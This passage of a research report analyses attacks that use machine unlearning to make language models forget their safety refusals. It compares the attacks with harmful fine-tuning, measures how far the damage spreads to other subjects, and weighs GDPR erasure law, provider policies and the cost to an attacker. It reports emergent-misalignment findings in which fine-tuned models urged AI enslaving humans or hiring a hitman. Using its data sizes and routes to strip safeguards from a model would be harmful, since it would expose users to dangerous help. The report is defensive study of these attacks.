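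Song and colleagues checked the "unsafe" replies from the affected gradient-ascent runs by hand to find the broken ones. After Phi had forgotten its own refusals, 48.6% of its "unsafe" replies were broken, which matches 51 of the 105 that LLaMA-Guard flagged on HEx-PHI. Removing them leaves 54 unsafe replies out of 300, or 18% instead of the reported 35%. The original rate was 5%, so gradient ascent did make the model more harmful, but the increase was 13 percentage points rather than the 30 in the table.

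The classifier probably labeled many other broken replies safe. Song and colleagues state that most of this model's replies to harmful instructions had broken down. If that was true on HEx-PHI, at least 150 of the 300 replies were nonsense, and LLaMA-Guard must have labeled around 100 of them safe. We therefore can't correct for the broken replies by assuming that it always labels nonsense unsafe.

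Song and colleagues kept the Llama run with gradient ascent in their comparison because most of its replies were intact, but they don't report how many of the flagged replies were broken. I would therefore treat the run's 42.7% as an upper limit on coherent unsafe replies.

They attribute the broken replies to the instability of gradient ascent and to its especially strong forgetting. Instability fits better, because Phi's retention degree was 0.4 after both gradient ascent and DPO, and 0.3 after NPO, yet the DPO and NPO models did not mostly produce nonsense. Phi's utility score after gradient ascent was almost unchanged at 59.1, because the model broke down only on harmful instructions, which the utility tests don't contain.

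A separate group has since found the same fault in the classifier. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks. One of them, a Qwen model trained to answer multiple-choice science questions, learned the answer format too well and began to reply to safety prompts with single characters. Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these replies as unsafe.

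Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. For the Qwen model, harmfulness scores tended to rise with perplexity. They conclude that the classifier had misclassified a lack of ability as a lack of safety.

The choice of judge can matter even when the replies are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ordinary instructions, which were unlikely to make them produce nonsense, and found that LLaMA-Guard's harmfulness scores didn't agree well with a second classifier's verdicts on whether the model had complied. The increases in Song and colleagues' experiments are so large that DPO and NPO probably did destroy most of the refusals, but a different judge could change a score of 67% by quite a bit.

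One remedy is to give garbled text its own label. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses five labels: safe and coherent, harmful, failure to refuse, gibberish, and gibberish with harmful elements. A provider using such a judge could tell whether an update had made the model dangerous or merely incoherent. It would want to reject the update either way, but the repairs might be quite different.

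### Differences between kinds of harm

The overall scores also don't show differences between subjects. Song and colleagues counted Llama's harmful replies in each of HEx-PHI's ten categories, which have 30 instructions each. Every method increased the total, but the count stayed relatively low for hate, harassment and violence and was consistently high for malware. Task-vector subtraction caused the smallest overall increase, which was also the least evenly spread across categories.

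Song and colleagues suspect that Llama's safety training covered some subjects more thoroughly than others. That is plausible, but the classifier may also detect harmful code more easily than threatening messages, or the model may be better at writing code. Thirty prompts per category is too few for fine comparisons. If a model gives unsafe replies to half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. The pattern for malware and hate deserves some weight because it appeared with several methods, but I wouldn't rank the categories in between.

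### Have other researchers found the same thing?

No other group seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with the same models and forget sets. Song and colleagues released their code and data, and they estimate that the unlearning experiments take less than one GPU-hour per model. The release isn't evidence that the results are right, because USENIX Security, which published the paper in August 2025, requires every accepted paper to make its materials available. According to its *Badges* page, the conference gives a separate badge to papers whose main results its reviewers have reproduced.

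Mushtaq and colleagues came closest to replicating this experiment. They followed much the same procedure, using NPO on the refusals of two larger models with about 7 billion parameters each. But their purpose was to let a model answer questions on one subject, as a medical or security company might want, without training it on harmful examples.

Mushtaq and colleagues tested the models on 100 cybersecurity prompts kept out of the forget set. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% and Qwen's from 93% to 10%. When they targeted refusals on safety instead, Mistral's rate on that subject fell from 94% to about 37% and Qwen's from 98% to about 18%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 1.1 points, but the researchers had deliberately stopped training before general ability could drop much.

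These results support the main finding with different models, prompts and measurements. They don't confirm the harmfulness scores, because Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals, not how harmful the new replies were.

Mushtaq and colleagues also found a case where unlearning initially failed. They usually trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they did this with Qwen's safety refusals, the model kept refusing but began to write its refusals as computer code. They had to train all of the model's weights to bring the refusal rate down to 18%. A model can evidently forget its usual way of refusing and still refuse in another way, so a low retention degree wouldn't guarantee that an attack had worked.

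Both groups used small models, and Mushtaq and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for larger ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that size alone offers little protection. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in 16 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Despite the title, they fine-tuned the models on harmless data rather than unlearning a forget set. Song and colleagues' test on a large commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a much smaller effect, raising its HEx-PHI score from 7.7% to at most 17.0%. They think the safeguards OpenAI applies while the model is answering probably account for most of the difference, so the result reveals little about how much the model's own tendency to refuse had weakened.

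## How does forgetting refusals compare with harmful fine-tuning, and how far does the damage spread?

Researchers knew that harmful fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals well before anyone tried to do so with unlearning. It is also better studied, which makes it a useful baseline for a forget request.

### What a few harmful examples can do

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 0.3% of Llama-2's scored a 5. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised those rates to 88.8% and 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised them to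 91.8% and 80.0%. For Llama-2, the ten-example run took only five training steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also did some damage. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses was 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (up from 5.5% with the system prompt used for that test) and 16.1% for Llama. A customer could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

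Both models are now obsolete, so these percentages don't show what a current commercial service would allow. Qi and colleagues also told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, and OpenAI may have added safeguards since. The basic finding has held up, though. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiments, for example, harmless fine-tuning data weakened refusals in 16 models.

Ten examples is far fewer than the roughly 500 refusals that Song and colleagues submitted in their main unlearning tests. The two groups used different models and judges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but there is a reason to expect fine-tuning to need less data. In the earlier example, a refusal has a probability of 95% and "Sure" has 3%. Fine-tuning on a compliant answer minimizes −log p for "Sure". A step of size s on the logits raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.97s and lowers the refusal's by 0.95s, closing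 the gap between them by 1.92s. A gradient ascent step on the refusal lowers its logit by 0.05s and raises that of "Sure" by 0.03s, closing the gap by only 0.08s.

The first fine-tuning step is thus 24 times as effective in this example. NPO has no advantage over gradient ascent here, since its weight w starts at 1. The real difference is probably much smaller, because common optimizers rescale the gradient and both methods change the model's weights rather than its logits.

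Fine-tuning also specifies the answer that should replace the refusal. Because unlearning does not, the model may end up refusing in a different way, as Qwen did when it began to refuse in computer code.

### The two methods on the same subjects

Mushtaq and colleagues provide the best direct comparison because they applied both refusal unlearning and harmful fine-tuning to the same two models and subjects. For fine-tuning, they replaced the refusals in the forget set with compliant answers. The cybersecurity answers came from the older Mistral model, and the safety answers came from SmolLM, a small open model.

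The table gives the refusal rate on the targeted subject.

| Model and target | Original | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, safety | 94.0% | 25.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen, safety | 98.0% | 13.2% | 18.3% |

Mushtaq and colleagues say unlearning performed better on cybersecurity, but they tested only 100 prompts, and gaps of 1.5 and 3 points are far too small to show which method is stronger. On safety, fine-tuning removed more refusals in both models, but if those scores also came from about 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on Mistral's 11-point gap would be about 13 points either way. The safest reading is that the two methods removed refusals to a similar extent, though fine-tuning may be stronger on a broad subject.

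Some of the fall in the safety figures might also have been measured on prompts that the models had trained on. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the safety test set only as a subset of their safety collection and do not say whether they kept it out of training.

Unlearning did less damage to general ability than fine-tuning. When the target was safety, fine-tuning lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.7 to 65.5, while unlearning left it at 71.5. Mistral lost 2.2 points with fine-tuning and 1.1 with unlearning. Fine-tuning might have done less damage with better training answers. The compliant answers came from a much weaker model, and training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them is likely to make it worse at other things.

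An unlearning run that used no harmful example answers damaged the targeted refusals about as much as a fine-tuning run that relied on them. Whether unlearning is also easier for an attacker depends on cost and access.

### Spillover to other subjects

Mushtaq and colleagues used prompts on six other subjects to test for spillover, the loss of refusals on subjects outside the forget set. The next table shows the results when safety was the target. "Safety" here refers to prompts about physical safety, a narrower meaning than in the rest of this report.

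| Subject tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, unlearned | Qwen, original | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0% | 25.8% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 45.0% | 39.5% | 100% | 34.5% | 62.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 71.0% |
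| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 30.2% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 17.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% |

Both unlearning and fine-tuning reduced refusals on subjects they did not target, and which method reduced them more depended on the model. Averaged over the six untargeted subjects, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 60.0% to 31.5% with unlearning and to 35.2% with fine-tuning. Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 35.2% with unlearning and to 25.5% with fine-tuning. After unlearning, Mistral refused only 10% of the cybersecurity prompts, a lower rate than on safety, the subject the forget set targeted.

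The damage spread much less when the models unlearned refusals on cybersecurity. Mistral's refusal rate on safety fell from 94% to 64%, but none of its other scores fell by more than about 6 points. Qwen's rate on safety fell from 98% to 91%, and its largest loss was on sensitive content, from 35.0% to 24.6%. Providers can't assume that a request that sounds narrow will affect only its subject, though some subjects seem easier to isolate than others.

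Mushtaq and colleagues also tracked spillover in Qwen during training. At several points, they measured the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions for the first token of the reply. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.) The divergence on the other subjects kept growing as safety unlearning continued, so longer training causes more spillover.

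The bias and toxicity scores in their results measure something different from ordinary refusal rates. For most subjects, a judge model decided whether the reply declined or deflected the request. For bias and toxicity, it decided whether the reply was biased or toxic, and the score is the percentage of replies that were not. The bias prompts came from a benchmark that asks, for instance, which of two people of different religions probably committed a crime. There is no evidence against either person, so a good answer is that nobody can tell.

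Mistral's score fell from 96.5% to 39.5% on 200 such questions, so its biased answers rose from about 7 to 121. Unlearning may have released stereotypes that the model learned in pretraining. Or the model may have merely stopped answering "nobody can tell" and started picking one of the two people more or less at random. Counting how often its choice matched the stereotype would help separate these explanations, but Mushtaq and colleagues report only the overall score.

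### Do overlapping representations explain the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that unlearning spreads between subjects that the model represents similarly. To test this, they ran 200 prompts on each subject through the original model and recorded the layer 5 activations at the last token of each prompt. They chose layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the computation that determines refusal starts around there.

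They then subtracted the average activation for a subject and found its first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. They called this the subject's concept vector. If c is that vector and h is an activation from a prompt on another subject, their measure of overlap is the cosine similarity

(c·h) / (‖c‖ ‖h‖).

In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector overlapped most with safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped broadly with prompts on every other subject. The spillover followed the same pattern, with unlearning cybersecurity mainly affecting safety and unlearning safety affecting almost everything.

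The match is suggestive, but it rests on two interventions and one layer, and a correlation doesn't show that overlap causes spillover. The safety prompts came from several general benchmarks, so they probably covered a wider range of requests than the cybersecurity prompts, which came from one. A more varied forget set could produce both the broad overlap and the broad spillover. If all subjects share a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues' work suggests, weakening that direction would also cause spillover, even if the model represents those subjects differently.

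Another problem with using Qwen as confirmation is that unlearning its safety refusals required full-model training, while the cybersecurity run did not. The broader damage from the safety run may partly reflect the heavier training.

It is also debatable whether the concept vector measures a concept. After the average is subtracted, the first principal component shows how prompts *within* a subject differ from one another. That direction might reflect prompt length or whether the prompt is a question, neither of which has much to do with cybersecurity.

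Fine-tuning provides better evidence for the general idea. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on narrow harmful datasets, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They tested the models on 822 unrelated prompts and had another model score the replies for "evilness" from 0 to 100. They also measured how far each prompt's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts.

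Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the reply was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only about −0.07, so the training created most of the pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict a model's alignment scores afterwards.

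The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single reply. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before computing it, which removes much of the noise, and they report the best-performing layer, although other layers showed the same trend. Adding a random token to the end of a question could also change how harmful the replies were, but distance barely predicted those changes, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12 across three models.

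Their models learned harmful answers rather than unlearning refusals, so applying the result to forget requests is an inference. The result does suggest a proper test of Mushtaq and colleagues' account. Researchers could unlearn refusals on a dozen subjects, one at a time with equal training, and check whether overlap measured beforehand predicts which other refusals disappear.

### Keeping refusals on other subjects

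If unlearning spreads through refusals that nobody wanted to remove, an obvious remedy is to put some of those refusals in the retain set. Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the safety runs with the loss

L = w₁ L_NPO + w₂ × average of −log p(y|x) over the retain set.

The second term is ordinary training on the retained examples, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two terms. The retain set contained refusals in equal proportions from the other subjects, along with harmless Alpaca examples to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. The researchers tried retain sets one, two and three times the size of the forget set and reported the best results.

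| Subject tested | Mistral, unlearned | Mistral, with refusals retained | Qwen, unlearned | Qwen, with refusals retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 36.6% | 40.9% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.0% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 39.5% | 56.5% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 96.5% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Sensitive content | 16.7% | 33.3% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Medical and legal | 16.7% | 26.0% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
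| Privacy | 9.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The remedy hardly affected the targeted safety refusals, and the models still lost most of them. In other areas the results were mixed. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity returned to slightly above its original 67%, but its bias score recovered less than a third of what it had lost, and Qwen's privacy score didn't change.

The retained refusals recovered about 63% of Mistral's loss and 38% of Qwen's, averaged over the six untargeted subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues write in their abstract that the method can "largely, if not fully" restore alignment. That somewhat overstates the Mistral result and doesn't fit Qwen's, especially since both results come from the best of several settings.

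The same retain set worked better with fine-tuning. It raised Qwen's average on the untargeted subjects from 25.5% to 58.3%, and Mistral's to 68.6%, above its starting level. One possible reason is that the two terms in the unlearning loss conflict. Refusals on different subjects often open with the same few words, so the forget term lowers the probability of an opening like "I cannot" while the retain term raises it. Fine-tuning on compliant answers lowers the probability of refusal indirectly, on the harmful prompts it trains on, which may interfere less with refusals on other prompts.

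In past experiments, adding refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly preserved safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 refusals. The refusals reduced the rate of the most harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% rate before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca data instead, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

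For a provider, the more serious limitation is that Mushtaq and colleagues drew their retained refusals from the subjects on which they tested the model, where they already knew the damage was. The experiment doesn't show what happened to refusals on other subjects. An operator who fills a retain set from a list of known risks would likewise not know what happened to refusals on subjects missing from that list.

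### Is this "emergent misalignment"?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spillover "emergent misalignment". The term comes from a different experiment, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave alarming replies to ordinary questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user with marital trouble hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

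A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help to people who ask for it, while an emergently misaligned model can harm users who didn't ask for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues tested this distinction with models they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied without showing the broad misalignment of the insecure-code models, which mostly still refused explicit harmful requests.

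Other groups have made the same distinction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and concluded that emergent misalignment mainly involves harmful answers to harmless questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes it from an ordinary jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

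By this standard, most of Mushtaq and colleagues' results look like a partial jailbreak that spread beyond its target. The word "emergent" also fits poorly. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues justify the word on the grounds that the effect grows with model size and could not be predicted from smaller models. Mushtaq and colleagues tested only one size of model, and a spread between refusals is fairly unsurprising if those refusals share wording and a common direction.

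There is still a case for the term "emergent misalignment." Some of the "refusals" that Mushtaq and colleagues removed were sensible advice. One of their example safety prompts is a question about whether to put a fork in a wall socket, and the original model plainly warned against it. If a model unlearned that warning and told the user to go ahead, its answer would be very close to the harmful advice in Betley and colleagues' experiments. The biased answers may be another example. The term is also being used more loosely, since Li and colleagues list the unlearning work among studies that extend the conditions for emergent misalignment.

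In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training, letting it drift back towards the behavior of the pretrained model. This would make harmful fine-tuning more similar to forgetting refusals. He compared the pretrained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with the chat version, before and after training the chat version on insecure code. In one example, the pretrained and insecure-code versions gave a harmful answer similarly high probabilities, while the original chat version gave it a much lower one. He reports the same pattern across datasets.

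Erosion of safety training can't fully explain the misalignment that follows training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues also trained the pretrained version of that Qwen model on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a pretrained model trained on secure code did not. The pretrained model had no safety training to erode, so the insecure code must have added something. If erosion were the whole explanation, forgetting refusals would be a more direct way to the same result. Erosion may still account for part of the effect in chat models, and it describes the loss of refusals rather well.

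A separate dispute concerns how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good advice corrected their misaligned model, and that it then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when they returned to the bad data. Li and colleagues report that rewriting the training data in a different format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% without changing the content. Mushtaq and colleagues' retain-set remedy might also depend on the length or wording of the retained refusals, which is worth checking.

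The choice of term affects which tests a provider thinks to run. A model could pass a refusal test and still give dangerous advice to people with innocent questions. If a provider asks only innocent questions, it could miss that a model will help with almost any crime. Mushtaq and colleagues tested refusals but didn't ask Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, so it isn't known whether the models they tested would also have volunteered harmful ideas.

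## Would any provider carry out such a request?

In Song and colleagues' simplest scenario, a provider accepts unlearning requests from strangers and changes its model's weights to satisfy them. Large AI companies receive many deletion requests, but their published policies mostly describe deleting stored records, leaving data out of future training, or keeping personal details out of replies. A provider can do all of this without changing when a deployed model refuses. The scenario fits a company running its own private model better than it fits ChatGPT.

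### What the right to erasure covers

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, the grounds include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires it to keep the data.

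Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person, and a refusal such as "I can't assist with that" identifies nobody. A user who collected 500 refusals could ask the company to delete the chats they came from, since those belong to her account, but she would struggle to show that the model's weights contain anything about her.

It is harder to say whether a trained model contains personal data at all. The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps keep national regulators consistent. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. National regulators apply this test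 case by case, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a company can show that running its model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so Article 17 presumably gives nobody a right to have anything erased from the weights.

If the company processed personal data unlawfully, people can ask for deletion under the conditions in Article 17, and a regulator can order it without a request. The regulator might order the company to erase part of the training dataset. Where that isn't possible, it could order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB says regulators may weigh technical and financial feasibility and consider remedies such as retraining.

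The board lists unlearning among the optional safeguards. A company could let people report personal data that its model has memorized, along with instructions for reproducing it, and then use those reports to evaluate unlearning techniques. Other options are output filters and post-training methods that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Since the board requires none of these, a company might respond to a complaint by adding a filter instead of changing the model's weights, as researchers envision.

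Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models, although whether it does is "still very much up for debate". They think it would probably be extreme to read it as requiring the deletion of a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

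### Removing data and blocking output

Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the use of "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal means that the weights no longer reflect chosen training data, while suppression means that chosen content doesn't appear in the output. Neither guarantees the other. A company could delete every document that contains a certain phone number, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that sometimes produces the number, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. A filter could also block the number while the weights still encode it.

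Some complaints call for removal and others for suppression. A filter wouldn't satisfy someone who wants her data removed because a company trained on it without permission, but it could help someone who objects to what a chatbot tells strangers about her. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Google's search results is a precedent for suppression. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to hide the results in the relevant countries but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

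Gradient ascent and NPO don't suit either complaint well, because they can't guarantee removal and may damage the rest of the model. A cautious provider could reasonably prefer retraining for removal and a filter for suppression, and neither would have the effect the attacker wants.

The main argument on the other side is that the deadlines are short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it answers GDPR requests within a month, or up to three months in complex cases. That is too short for full retraining, and partial-retraining schemes such as SISA can't be added after a model has been trained. A future court or regulator might therefore decide that approximate unlearning is good enough.

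The results so far give a provider some reason to hesitate over even an ordinary privacy request, because unlearning can also remove related knowledge that the model should keep. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the requester supplies only a name or short description, because providers find it hard to audit forget sets that outsiders submit. The provider questions its own model about that person and builds a forget set from the answers. On a benchmark about famous people, NPO with these forget sets lowered the model's score on the targets from 0.68 to 0.33, but it also lowered the score on related facts from 0.69 to 0.40. Gradient ascent kept the score on related facts at 0.64 but lowered the target score only to 0.54.

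Filtering out refusals can have much the same effect for users as unlearning them, even though the weights don't change. Suppose a provider agreed to block the opening words of a refusal, and its system drew a new reply whenever the filter caught one. In the earlier example, the usual refusal had a probability of 95% and "Sure" had 3%. If the system discards every reply with the usual refusal, "Sure" will begin 60% of the replies that get through. The provider could avoid this by showing an error message instead of drawing a new reply.

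A filter also works only where the provider runs the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filter out, so a developer of open models has a stronger reason to change the weights themselves. Even then, copies of the old weights would remain available.

### What the companies say they do

Anthropic is the most explicit about models that already exist. If a user deletes a chat with Claude, the company won't use it to train future models, but the data stay in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

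Anthropic says it doesn't link training data to individuals, which limits its ability to find all the personal data gathered from the web about one person. It asks people who are worried about Claude's replies to send details such as screenshots or the prompt. It promises a reasonable effort to correct inaccurate replies but warns that the complexity of language models may make this impossible.

OpenAI also handles many of these complaints by limiting what ChatGPT outputs. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form for asking the company to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's replies. The requester has to list the personal details, link to chats containing them, give reasons and prove their identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against interests such as freedom of expression. The document doesn't say whether OpenAI keeps the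 information out with a filter, a change to the weights or some other method. The form would be awkward for an attacker trying to remove refusals, because a typical refusal contains no personal details to list.

OpenAI handles deleted chats separately. Under its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, it removes them from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. One exception is data it has already de-identified and separated from the account because the user allowed training. After that, OpenAI would presumably have trouble finding the refusals from one user's chats, even if it wanted to unlearn them. Users can also opt out of training, but the opt-out applies only to new conversations.

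Google's privacy page for its Gemini apps, updated in August 2026, covers objections to data processing and requests to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's replies. In 2024, Google described both as rights that people may have under laws such as the GDPR. A company can correct a reply with a filter, so a right to correction doesn't necessarily require it to change the model's weights.

The volume of requests is another reason to doubt that companies routinely unlearn. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248, or 98%, at least in part. OpenAI received more than 2,000 requests a day and responded in under 72 hours on average, so it could hardly have run an unlearning job, tested the model and released a new version for each one. Most of the requests were probably about accounts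 and stored chats.

Unlearning is also not technically ready for that volume of requests. Ren and colleagues list scale and handling successive requests among the problems that limit its wider use. The public unlearning service they describe is a scenario, not a named company's product.

OpenAI's consumer policy excludes content that it processes for business customers, whose own agreements apply instead. A business could negotiate unpublished terms for a custom model.

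### Who could ask a model to forget its refusals?

The following four cases are hypothetical. They differ in what right the person has to ask, and in whether granting the request would change a model's weights.

If a user spends an afternoon sending harmful requests to a chatbot and then deletes the chats, refusals included, the provider will probably grant the deletion because it is an ordinary request. Under Anthropic's policy, the deletion would not change the current model, and a future model's training data would lack only a few refusals among a great many. Deletion becomes dangerous only if the provider automatically feeds deleted chats into an approximate unlearning method. The damage might then occur even without an attacker, since people may be especially likely to delete conversations that embarrass them, and the deleted chats could therefore contain an unusually large share of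 refusals. Song and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests that the harmless chats in the batch would offer limited protection.

An annotator could also plausibly withdraw her demonstrations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers as a source of data, and Anthropic describes using prepared examples and human ratings to make its models safer. The annotator may remember or have kept the text used to train the model to refuse, whereas Song and colleagues had only a public substitute for it.

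She has relevant knowledge, but her legal claim is weaker. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data, so if the same basis covered her work, she would have no consent to withdraw. She could object, but the company could continue if it had compelling grounds, and keeping its model safe would be a strong argument. It could also argue that removing refusals might expose other people's private information, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for it. The simplest response would be to remove her name from the demonstrations and keep using them, which would resolve most privacy complaints but perhaps not a dispute over who owns the text.

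A licensor who withdraws a safety dataset would have the best chance of a legal claim on the weights. Anthropic obtains some training data by purchase or agreement, and says that limits agreed with suppliers help determine how long it keeps personal data. A licensor's claim would rest on contract or copyright, so it wouldn't matter that the refusals contain no personal data. The contract could cover trained models. Even if it didn't, US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing material, according to Bogen and colleagues, who also say it is unsettled how well unlearning could serve as a remedy.

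A deliberate attack by a licensor seems unlikely, because the licensor would need a dataset that an AI company wanted, and the company would know whom to sue. A commercial dispute that weakens a model by accident is more plausible. Both sides in such a dispute would know that it involved safety data, so the provider could negotiate or train on a replacement before dropping the old dataset.

The administrator of a company's private model needs no legal right to carry out an unlearning request. For example, a security firm might run an open model on its own servers, with one administrator handling requests from employees. The firm controls the weights, so it can remove whatever it chooses from the model. It might have a good reason to remove some refusals, such as letting its staff ask about malware.

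A malicious administrator would gain little from a forget request, because he could fine-tune the model directly. The greater risk is that an ordinary employee submits a file of refusals and an administrator runs it through an unlearning tool without reading it. Of the four cases, this is the most plausible deliberate attack and the closest to what Song and colleagues tested. It still requires a company that performs unlearning on request, even though a filter might be easier, and the damage would be limited to people who can use the private model.

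Song and colleagues ran their attack themselves, so it isn't evidence that anyone has tried this on a real service. A real attempt could leave little public trace, because OpenAI's annual totals don't show what people wanted deleted, and a company whose private model had stopped refusing harmful requests would have no obvious reason to announce it.

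## Is an unlearning service a cheaper route for an attacker than a fine-tuning service?

An attacker who wants a model's help with a crime would probably find fine-tuning cheaper than unlearning. Companies sell fine-tuning for very little and let the customer keep the result, whereas large providers don't appear to offer unlearning to the public. This comparison doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to damage a model that other people use, because a fine-tuning customer normally can't change that model.

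Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that the filters of real services increasingly block harmful fine-tuning but can still let forget requests through. Their main evidence is an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the experiment used a fine-tuning service to imitate unlearning, so it supports only part of the claim.

### What would each route cost?

The table compares a commercial fine-tuning service with the unlearning service in Song and colleagues' scenario, which changes a shared model when a user asks. Most of the right-hand column is therefore hypothetical.

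| | Fine-tuning service | Unlearning service |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | As few as 10 harmful examples in 2023, but filters now reject many such files | About 500 refusals in the main tests, though 50 still had an effect |
| Who pays for computing | The attacker, often only a few dollars | The provider |
| Control over training | The attacker chooses the answers and some settings | The provider chooses the method and settings |
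| Moderation of the data | Automatic checks on the file and the finished model | No established practice |
| Size of the effect | Large on open models and some commercial ones | Large on small open models, unknown on a commercial service |
| Traceability | One account, one file, one model | Possibly many requesters behind one update |
| Who is harmed | Mostly people the attacker targets with a private copy | Potentially every user of the shared model, and people those users target |

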